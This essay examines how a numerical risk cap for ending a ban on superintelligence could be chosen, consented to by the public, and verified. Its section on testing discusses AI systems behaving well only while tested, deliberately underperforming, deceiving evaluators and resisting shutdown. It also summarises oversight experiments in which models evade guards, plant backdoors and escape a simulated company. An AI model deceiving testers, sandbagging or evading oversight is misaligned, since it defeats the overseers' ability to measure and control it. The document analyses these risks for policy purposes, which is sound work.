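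Many people have also thought little about the subject. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. In Britain, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, and about 9% named AI. Both surveys predate the AI incidents and resignations of summer and autumn 2026, which may have made the danger seem more real.

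### How much risk people would accept

Surveys can also ask people whether they would accept a specific risk. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues did this in a 2025 survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*).

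That places the median acceptable risk at around 1% for this particular bargain, but it is only one point in the distribution. About half of the public would refuse a 1% risk, and we don't know whether those people would accept one in a thousand, one in a million or no risk at all.

Respondents to the same survey answered a more general question very differently. Noetel reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where he puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. A 1% risk is 300,000 times higher. The two questions measure different things, since a passenger takes many flights and humanity might build superintelligence only once. The 1% question also included enormous benefits in return for the risk. Still, a legislator who wanted the public to choose the probability cap could get a lax limit from one question and an extremely strict one from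 the other.

Noetel reports that 80% of respondents would also support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. This doesn't show that they would agree to build it once the risk reached 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the one-in-a-million cap used as an example earlier.

A better survey would divide a large sample at random and offer each group the same benefits with a different risk, from one in ten down to one in a billion. The results would show what share of the public accepts each level. If a law required two-thirds support, its probability cap would be the highest risk that at least two-thirds accepted, and people would know what risk they had agreed to.

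### Polls, referendums, assemblies and legislatures

The cheapest formal test is a repeated poll in which support must lead by a set margin. The AI Policy Institute's poll of 1,007 voters took only two days, and pollsters could ask the same question in most countries. But the answers would be poor evidence of public support where people fear punishment for disagreeing with their government.

A poll can also show enough support to meet a legal threshold when true support is slightly below it. Suppose the law requires 60% support and the true figure is 58%. A random poll of 1,000 people would show 60% or more about one time in ten. If the government polled every month and lifted the ban the first time a poll reached 60%, the ban would have about a 70% chance of ending within a year, even if support stayed at 58%. If the law instead required three such results in a row, the chance that any given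 three polls would all reach 60% would be about one in a thousand.

Real changes of opinion are harder to handle. An earlier survey by Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of people expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 34% expected more good than harm in their daily lives and 53% expected more harm than good. The questions differ, but the size of the change suggests that a majority might not last long. Polls also differ on which age groups are most worried. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rises steeply with age, whereas an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found people under 30 more concerned than those over 60.

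A referendum comes closest to consent within one country because every voter can take part. It is also the most expensive option, since the state must run a national ballot after months of campaigning. Governments usually find the result hard to ignore, which makes it more stable than a poll result, but that stability is a drawback if new evidence of danger appears a month later. If several countries held referendums, someone would have to decide how to combine the results. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so a single worldwide count would let a few large countries outvote many small ones. Requiring a majority in every country would give each country a veto.

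A citizens' assembly is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, question experts and discuss the issue before voting. It costs far more per person than a poll, because members need travel, pay and several weeks of time, but much less in total than a referendum. The lottery is essential because an assembly of volunteers could be as unrepresentative as the audience at a public event on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who had chosen to attend a discussion at Harvard. Before it began, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

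Even a fair lottery can select an unrepresentative assembly. If 55% of the whole public would support a project after hearing the evidence, an assembly of 100 would still produce a 60% majority nearly one time in five. A larger assembly, or several meeting separately, would be more reliable. Assemblies can work well internationally, because organisers can draw members from the whole world and hire interpreters. But a few hundred members would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom would never have heard of the assembly.

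Automated interviews might let more people take part. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) includes instructions for an AI interviewer that asks participants for their opinions one question at a time. Such an interviewer would be cheap to run in many languages, but a government would have to make sure that it was not also persuading people.

A vote of the legislature costs almost nothing extra, and members can summon witnesses and read confidential evidence. The decision is also easy to reverse, since a new majority can repeal it. Several countries could act together by ratifying a treaty. But representatives may have no mandate on superintelligence. If only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, most are choosing their representatives for other reasons, and a vote to lift the ban would be weak evidence that the public wanted it lifted.

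Within a single country, a referendum is the best of the four for a decision that may be irreversible, provided that an assembly has first examined the evidence and polls have shown steady support. There is no worldwide equivalent. The closest practical substitute is probably a treaty that each country consents to in its own way, though some governments would decide without asking their people.

### Can the public judge a technical question?

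Critics can fairly object that most people can't tell whether a safeguard works. Elon University's *Poll*, a July 2025 survey of 1,005 US adults, found the public more likely than experts to say they didn't know how AI would affect human abilities. A commenter on thezvi's post doubted that any technology had ever met the Statement's criteria. The commenter blames moral panics and expects that requiring public support would stop AI more or less forever.

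The standard reply is that the public would judge whether a risk is acceptable and leave the technical work to engineers. Americans seem comfortable with this division. When Bryson Gillette asked in 2025 who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed closely by national regulators. They also don't seem to be panicking, since they preferred safety standards to a ban by about three to one.

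Better-informed people might not be easier to win over, either. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 72% of the highest scorers were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the lowest. But the test partly measured awareness of alarming facts, such as AI's ability to deceive people and resist shutdown, so people who were already worried may have scored higher. Among respondents who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development.

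The reply fails if experts can't agree on how large the risk is. People can decide whether to accept a risk of one in a million or one in ten, but they can't sensibly consent when respected scientists defend both figures for the same project. The scientific finding should therefore come first, and voters should see the estimated risk, the main dissents and the promised benefits before they decide. Their consent would apply only to the risk they were told about. If a later test showed that the risk was higher, the ban should return until the public had voted again.

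## Choosing the number for a probability cap

Voters can consent to a level of risk only if somebody has put a figure on it. With a probability cap, lawmakers write that figure into the ban itself, and they permit a system only if

P(catastrophe | the system is built) ≤ ε

The left side is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds the system, and ε (epsilon) on the right is the highest probability the law allows. Because the left side assumes the system is built, it excludes doubts about whether anyone will ever build superintelligence, which lower the estimates in surveys about AI in general.

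### What the formula leaves open

Lawmakers have to set a period for the cap, as well as decide whether it covers loss of human control or only extinction. A system that behaved well for twenty years and then seized power would satisfy a cap covering only the first year after its release. A yearly cap would keep applying, but a risk of 1% a year compounds to about 33% over 40 years.

The total risk also depends on how many systems people build. Suppose each of ten systems has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the total risk is about 9.6%. With a hundred systems, it would be about 63%. The total would be lower if the systems tended to fail together, as they may if they share a design and its flaws, but a legislator can't count on that.

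A cap on the total risk from all systems avoids this problem, but a regulator would have to divide the allowance among them. To keep the total for ten systems at 1%, it would have to hold each to about 0.1%, and it would need to know in advance that there would be ten. If the first developer's system used up the whole allowance, nobody else could build one. A total cap is still the better choice for extinction risk, because humanity has to survive all the systems.

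Lawmakers must also decide whether to judge the risk from superintelligence on its own or against the risk of not building it. Suppose that nuclear war and engineered diseases have a 2% chance of destroying humanity this century, and that a superintelligence would remove those dangers but has a 1% chance of destroying humanity itself. Building it would halve the total risk, but a cap of 0.1% would forbid it, while a rule that compared the risks with and without it would allow it. Developers would probably prefer the comparison, since they could also argue that a less careful rival will build superintelligence if they don't. That argument is weak under a ban that works, because the rival can't build it either.

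### Limits that people have proposed

The oldest figure comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set the atmosphere on fire. J. Robert Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the concern. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". According to Buck's article, the calculated chance was slightly lower.

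Compton's reported cap specifies both the event, the end of mankind, and the alternative to risking it. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million equals about 7,000 expected deaths. But Buck doesn't explain why Compton set the limit at three in a million rather than thirty.

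There are good reasons to doubt the story. Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He wrote in the 1970s, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Teller and two colleagues had calculated that burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Compton never saw these calculations. Compton may well have had a limit in mind, but the physicists who did the work found a physical reason why the disaster could not happen, rather than estimating a probability and judging it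 low enough. Nobody has found a comparable reason why superintelligence could not cause a disaster.

Horgan also misquotes the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the one in Buck's text. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats the smaller figure. The mistake has made little difference to anyone's argument, probably because people cite the number mainly to mean "very small".

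Max Tegmark revived Compton's example in 2025. He and three of his MIT students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence or risk it*. This would supply the left side of the formula, but somebody would still have to choose ε.

Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that some writers, including Stuart Russell, liken developing human-level AI to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, a player's risk of dying is about 17%. The comparison implies that 17% is far too high, but not how much lower the cap should be.

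In an online discussion about pausing AI, before OpenAI released GPT-5, one participant proposed a more specific limit. They would accept roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction from each new GPT model, given the benefits of AI, which might include protection against other threats to humanity. Another participant multiplied that risk by eight billion people and thought the result, 800,000 expected deaths per model, was wild. Someone replied that any choice between risks to all of humanity involves numbers this large. That is a fair answer if the model would prevent other catastrophes, since lowering another extinction risk by one in 10,000 would save 800,000 expected lives. But the limit applies to each model, so a hundred models at the limit would bring the total risk to about 1%.

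Some proposals require a cap but leave the number for later. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out a plan that Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The plan would allow only one international institution to train AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, around the size of ChatGPT at the time. Companies working on smaller but still dangerous systems would have to provide evidence that the risk of extinction was below "an acceptable threshold". Placing the burden of proof on developers rather than regulators is a valuable part of any cap, but "acceptable" is as vague as "safe".

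### Copying a limit from another industry

Lawmakers could copy a risk limit already in use. US aviation guidance, for example, calls for failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Using that number directly as ε would make the cap 3,000 times stricter than Compton's reported limit.

However, the probability used in aviation may not be the right thing to copy. A crash might kill 300 people, whereas extinction would kill eight billion. Keeping the expected deaths the same would require a limit of about one in 27 quadrillion, which no developer could convincingly claim to meet. Aviation limits also reflect the cost of safer aircraft and the value of flying. Nuclear safety goals raise similar difficulties.

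### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The alternative is to work out how much risk the benefits would justify. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this with a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, an AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, perhaps 10% a year instead of the normal 2%, but each year it runs, it also has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones looks for the T that maximizes expected wellbeing, which is the chance of survival multiplied by u(c), the wellbeing people get from consumption c.

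Running the AI for another year makes everyone richer but puts everything at risk again. It is worth continuing until

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six in the United States, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and the average person consumes about $40,000. If δ is 1%, the right side is ten. People should then run the AI until they are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If δ is 2%, the right side is only five. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on.

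In Jones's model, how long the AI should run depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, and the AI should run for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, the AI should run for only four and a half years, which makes people 57% richer at a total risk of 4%. Jones stresses that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2% for illustration.

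His second model is closer to a probability cap, because the AI poses a single risk at the moment people start using it. Jones adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each future year, giving later years less weight, and calls the total U. Using the AI is worthwhile if the risk is below a cut-off:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

With γ at 2, Jones's assumptions give a total of 325 without AI and 341.7 with AI-driven growth of 10% a year (the units are arbitrary). The cut-off is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350 and the cut-off to 7.1%, because when γ is 2, wellbeing can't rise more than one-sixth above the average American's present level.

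| Curvature of utility (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives raise the cut-off far more than infinite wealth does. Jones supposes that AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In his model, extra years of life don't lose their value as extra money does. Extinction would also take away years of life, so he can weigh the years gained directly against the years lost.

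These differences are large enough to reverse a decision. Miotti records that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Under Jones's model, a project with a risk of extinction in that range would be acceptable with γ near 1 and 10% growth, but not with γ at 2, unless the AI also halved the death rate. A legislator using this method would therefore need to know how much people value extra wealth and how far medicine would advance, and experts could disagree about both.

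There is some reason to prefer the lower rows of the table, because with γ at 1 or below, the model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in return for immediate infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economic studies use values above 1. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, although its author calls any such estimate very speculative. In that model, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is a good reason not to let developers choose the cap.

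### Bostrom's argument about timing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about superintelligence, considers a much larger gain in life expectancy. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. In his view, humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, since about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, he thinks, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching it would kill everyone with probability x, the launch raises average life expectancy when

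(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%, but that cut-off depends heavily on the medical forecast. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a cut-off of 33.3% in its tables if life expectancy rose only to 60 years.

The 97% figure applies only if people must choose between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer, and his assumptions then imply much lower caps. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Launching becomes better than waiting when the risk has fallen to

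(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If safety work achieves nothing, k is zero and the formula gives 97% again. If it removes 10% of the remaining risk each year (k is about 0.105), the cap is about 19%. Removing half the remaining risk each year lowers the cap to about 3.4%, and removing 99% lowers it to about 0.5%. Bostrom's published waiting times fit these figures. For example, he finds that if the risk falls 10% a year, people should wait 9.4 years before launching a system whose risk is now 50%. By then its risk would be about 19%.

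A ban gives researchers this kind of waiting time. If they made rapid progress during the ban, Bostrom's reasoning would support a strict cap. If the ban also stopped their work, waiting would achieve nothing, and the same reasoning would support accepting a very high risk. Jones says that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and that calculations like his apply only then.

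Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest after developers have a finished system to study but before they release it. He therefore often favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for months or a few years. A ban on building would rule this out. Supporters of the ban could reply that building a superintelligence is already dangerous, because it might escape while engineers were testing it. If they are right, the cap ε has to apply before construction, when the evidence is weakest.

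### People who do not exist yet

Critics object that such calculations leave out future generations. Bostrom says he considers only people alive today and leaves everyone else for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that he himself cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis gives this preference no weight. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk for the prospect of living to 1,000. Noetel's survey gives him some support, since half of its Australian respondents refused a 1% risk, though for a smaller benefit. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he says Bostrom does not discuss consent.

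The objection needs qualifying for Jones, because he counts people who are not yet born, though he gives later years less weight. One online critic complains in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* that Jones ignores the true arguments against extinction and so greatly overvalues options that risk it. When Jones gives the future more weight, the cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, assuming infinite consumption, γ at 2 and no medical progress. It would fall to zero if he didn't discount the future at all.

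Life extension reverses this result. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the cut-off from 30.4% to 91.2%. Future people would live longer too, and because Jones holds the birth rate constant, the population would grow faster for ever. To check whether this growth explains the whole effect, he supposes instead that the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. A planner who cared equally about all of them would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

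These very high figures depend on a choice between using AI now and never using it. Someone who cares about the distant future can accept a long wait, because a century's delay matters little if humanity might survive for millions of years. Bostrom acknowledges that, from this perspective, his own 2003 work supports very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction. On this view, no fixed ε is right, and the ban should continue as long as waiting still makes superintelligence appreciably safer.

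Even if we consider only people alive today, expected years of life may be the wrong measure. Bostrom's calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the survivors. Few people would accept the second. Jones acknowledges that his model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of a tenth of the population. He adds that many people feel the two are different, which could justify lower cut-offs.

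### Whether a number is clearer than words

The figures range from Compton's reported three in a million to Bostrom's 97%, which is more than 300,000 times higher. A campaigner who calls for a numerical limit has therefore said very little until she names the number and explains what it covers. Until then, a cap is no clearer in this respect than the Statement on Superintelligence.

Stating a number shows how much people disagree. If Compton and Bostrom had both promised to go ahead only if the risk was "low enough", nobody would have known how far apart they were. With figures, other people can look for the source of the difference. Much of it comes from assumptions about life extension and whether waiting helps, which researchers can study. The rest comes from how much weight people give to future generations, and legislators would have to settle that by a vote.

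Some of the proposed figures are more suitable than others for ending a ban. The highest ones depend on the assumption that delay achieves nothing, but supporters of a ban want delay so that researchers can make superintelligence safer. Some of the medical benefits might also come from weaker AI, which a ban on superintelligence could still allow. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would justify waiting considerably longer. These points and the public's reluctance to accept even a 1% risk suggest a total cap below 1%, but the models provide no good reason to choose one in a thousand over one in a million.

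The choice of number may not affect any decision for some time. The median risk estimate in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%. The question covered AI in general, but a superintelligence with that level of risk would exceed both a 5% cap and a one-in-a-million cap. The number will begin to matter when a developer can credibly argue that its system's risk is below 1%. Lawmakers should choose it before then, because a company with a finished design and a risk estimate of 0.3% will argue that 0.5% is a reasonable limit.

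## Can anyone show that a probability cap has been met

A company that puts its system's risk at 0.3% would have to show regulators where the figure came from. It could count failures in tests, calculate the risk from a theory of how the system behaves, or ask experts for their judgement. Engineers rely on all three methods for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but the methods work much less well for a superintelligence.

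### Counting failures in tests

Suppose engineers run n independent trials and see no failures. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that such a record leaves plausible, they set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than about 3/n. Supporting a claim of 0.3% takes about a thousand trials without a failure, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million.

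In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software that flies aircraft against a common requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this requirement would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

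Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. But each bug was rarer than the last and took longer to find. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can justify only "relatively modest" claims about reliability.

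A lax cap would require only a thousand trials, which is manageable. The harder problem is that trials of a superintelligence would not be independent. The 3/n rule assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a superintelligence could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, three million clean trials would reveal little more than one. Developers already take a weaker version of this possibility seriously. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases include a scenario in which developers can't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming on tests of its abilities.

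Engineers also couldn't repeat the most important trial, in which a superintelligence has a real opportunity to take over the world, because they can't restart the world as they can a simulation. If each such trial carried a one-in-a-million risk, three million trials would have a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe they were meant to rule out. Engineers would have to test the system inside a secure enclosure, and passing those tests would show only how it behaves when it has little chance of taking over.

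Results for one system may not apply to the next, either. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had proved more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Tests that found no problems in the older model would have given false reassurance about the newer one, and a superintelligence would differ from both far more than they differ from each other.

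### Calculating the risk from theory

A good theory can support a claim about events that nobody has seen. Astronomers have never watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but they can estimate how often such impacts happen from the laws of motion and the frequency of small impacts. Researchers have begun to look for similar regularities in the control of AI.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set out the method behind the "Compton constant" that Max Tegmark, one of the paper's four authors, wants AI companies to calculate. They study scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems that people trust supervise stronger ones that people don't. They treat this as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent, called Houdini, that tries to evade it. Language models played both roles in four games, and their results gave each model a separate Elo rating,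 the type of score used in chess, for each role. A guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They fitted lines to the results to predict what happens as the gap between guard and Houdini grows. They also considered chains of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives the success rate with the best number of steps, when the strongest system is 400 points of general ability above the first guard.

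| Game | What the guard has to do | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after two stronger models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would win Debate half the time, so even the best of these results is barely better than guessing. However, differences between the games could help designers. In Debate and Wargames, guards improved as their general ability increased, while Houdinis hardly did. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped Houdinis more than guards.

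These percentages are not estimates of the risk from superintelligence. Engels and colleagues told the models to behave deceptively, and they acknowledge that a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. Each pair of models played 50 wargames, and by the 3/n rule even 50 straight wins for the guard would show only that its risk of losing was below about 6%. Under the Elo formula, the guard would have to be 2,400 points better than Houdini at the game for that risk to be one in a million, and 50 games could not confirm such a lead.

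Even an accurate figure for a single act of oversight would leave the question of how often people have to repeat it. If control has a probability p of failing permanently in each period of length τ, Engels and colleagues calculate a half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control has fallen to one half:

half-life = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

At a risk of 1% a year, this comes to about 69 years.

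A mathematical proof of safety would avoid extrapolating from games, but it would need strong assumptions. It would require a precise definition of catastrophe and a model of the world that predicts the effects of the system's actions, including how people respond to them. The proof would also hold only if the computers and their operators behaved as it assumed. Even for ordinary software, Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, find formal verification practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Developers train today's leading AI models on data and don't choose the internal steps that a proof would have to follow. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does offer a protocol with formal guarantees for supervising AI agents in use. But those guarantees hold only under certain conditions, and a regulator would still need evidence that a superintelligence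 would stay within them.

### Asking experts

Without enough tests or an adequate theory, a regulator would have to rely on judgement. People can check a weather forecaster's judgement by counting how often it rained on the days when she gave a 10% chance of rain. They couldn't check a forecast about a superintelligence project this way, because the project would have only one outcome, and nobody would survive to check the forecast if that outcome were extinction.

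A record of predicting other events makes a forecast of AI catastrophe more credible only if those events are similar enough to such a catastrophe. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no past event is similar enough. Forecasters have compared AI catastrophe with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

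The two also show that a good forecasting record is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better record under a logarithmic score, a common way of scoring forecasts, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

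For a probability cap, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and scoring can reveal an underestimate sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a one-in-a-million chance to each of 3,000 independent events whose true chance is one in a thousand. There is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, in which case the logarithmic score would penalize her heavily. This test can't be applied to superintelligence because there aren't 3,000 events comparable to building one.

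Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, so organisers can score them without waiting years for the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it worked in some settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. But where evidence is scarce, they expect forecasters to copy published medians, so the estimates could converge without becoming more accurate. In the 2022 tournament that found a tenfold gap between the estimates of AI experts and superforecasters, few participants changed their minds, although they were paid for persuading others.

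### The chance that the argument is wrong

Whichever method a developer uses, its final figure depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

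Suppose a developer's report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A regulator thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is ten times a one-in-a-million cap. The total would be almost the same if the report had put the risk at zero. To meet the cap, the regulator would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the report had no serious flaw.

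Few arguments deserve that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. The literature on superintelligence contains such errors too; for example, Engels and colleagues give Compton's figure as three in 100,000, ten times what Pearl Buck reported.

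Copying errors are the easiest kind to catch, but a correct calculation can also rest on a model that leaves something out. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. They had ignored reactions involving lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb, which turned out to supply most of the energy. These experts in a mature science knew that a mistake could kill people, and fallout from the test did kill a Japanese fisherman.

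Developers could make a sound safety argument for each superintelligence separately and still miss the danger of using them together. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, which can start when many connected banks become fragile and no single bank is to blame.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any mistake in it that matters will mean the true risk is higher. With an estimate of 50%, doubt about the argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues also consider the possibility that they are wrong themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would be enough to raise some one-in-a-billion estimates about a hundredfold.

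The problem is much less serious for a lax cap. If the argument of the company that claims a risk of 0.3% has a one-in-100 chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it is, the total risk is about 0.4%, which would still meet a cap of 0.5%. People could disagree about those inputs, but they would at least be discussing the system, rather than mostly discussing how often careful people make mistakes, as they would with a cap of one in a million.

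A second argument can reduce the doubt, but as with agreement among scientists, it helps much less if it shares the first one's mistakes. People can make the same mistakes even when they work separately. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

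### Reviews of particle colliders

Physicists have already had to argue that an experiment's risk of destroying the Earth was very small. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, critics feared that the collider might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space, and the stars have survived. From this evidence, a group of physicists calculated that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

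According to Ord and colleagues, the calculation needed about 30 steps. If each step had just a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The true risk could then stay within two in a billion only if the chance of disaster, given an error, were below about one in 1.5 million. The reviewers had given no reason to think it was that low.

The argument did contain a flaw, which Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. People can only observe a universe in which their planet has survived, so we would see an intact Earth even if such disasters were common. Our survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. If their own argument was sound, the collider was safe, but Brookhaven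 had relied on a flawed safety report for five years.

The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, was better protected against such mistakes because it had three arguments, each a backup in case the one before it failed. Critics feared that the collider would create black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano first argued that any such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have done any damage the collider could do. If that was wrong too, black holes dangerous to the Earth would have consumed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

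Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A number that small is almost useless as a measure of the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the physics or arithmetic is far greater. Ord and colleagues thought the review should not settle the question. The collider has since run for years without a catastrophe, but we would expect that whether the risk had been one in a trillion or one in 10,000.

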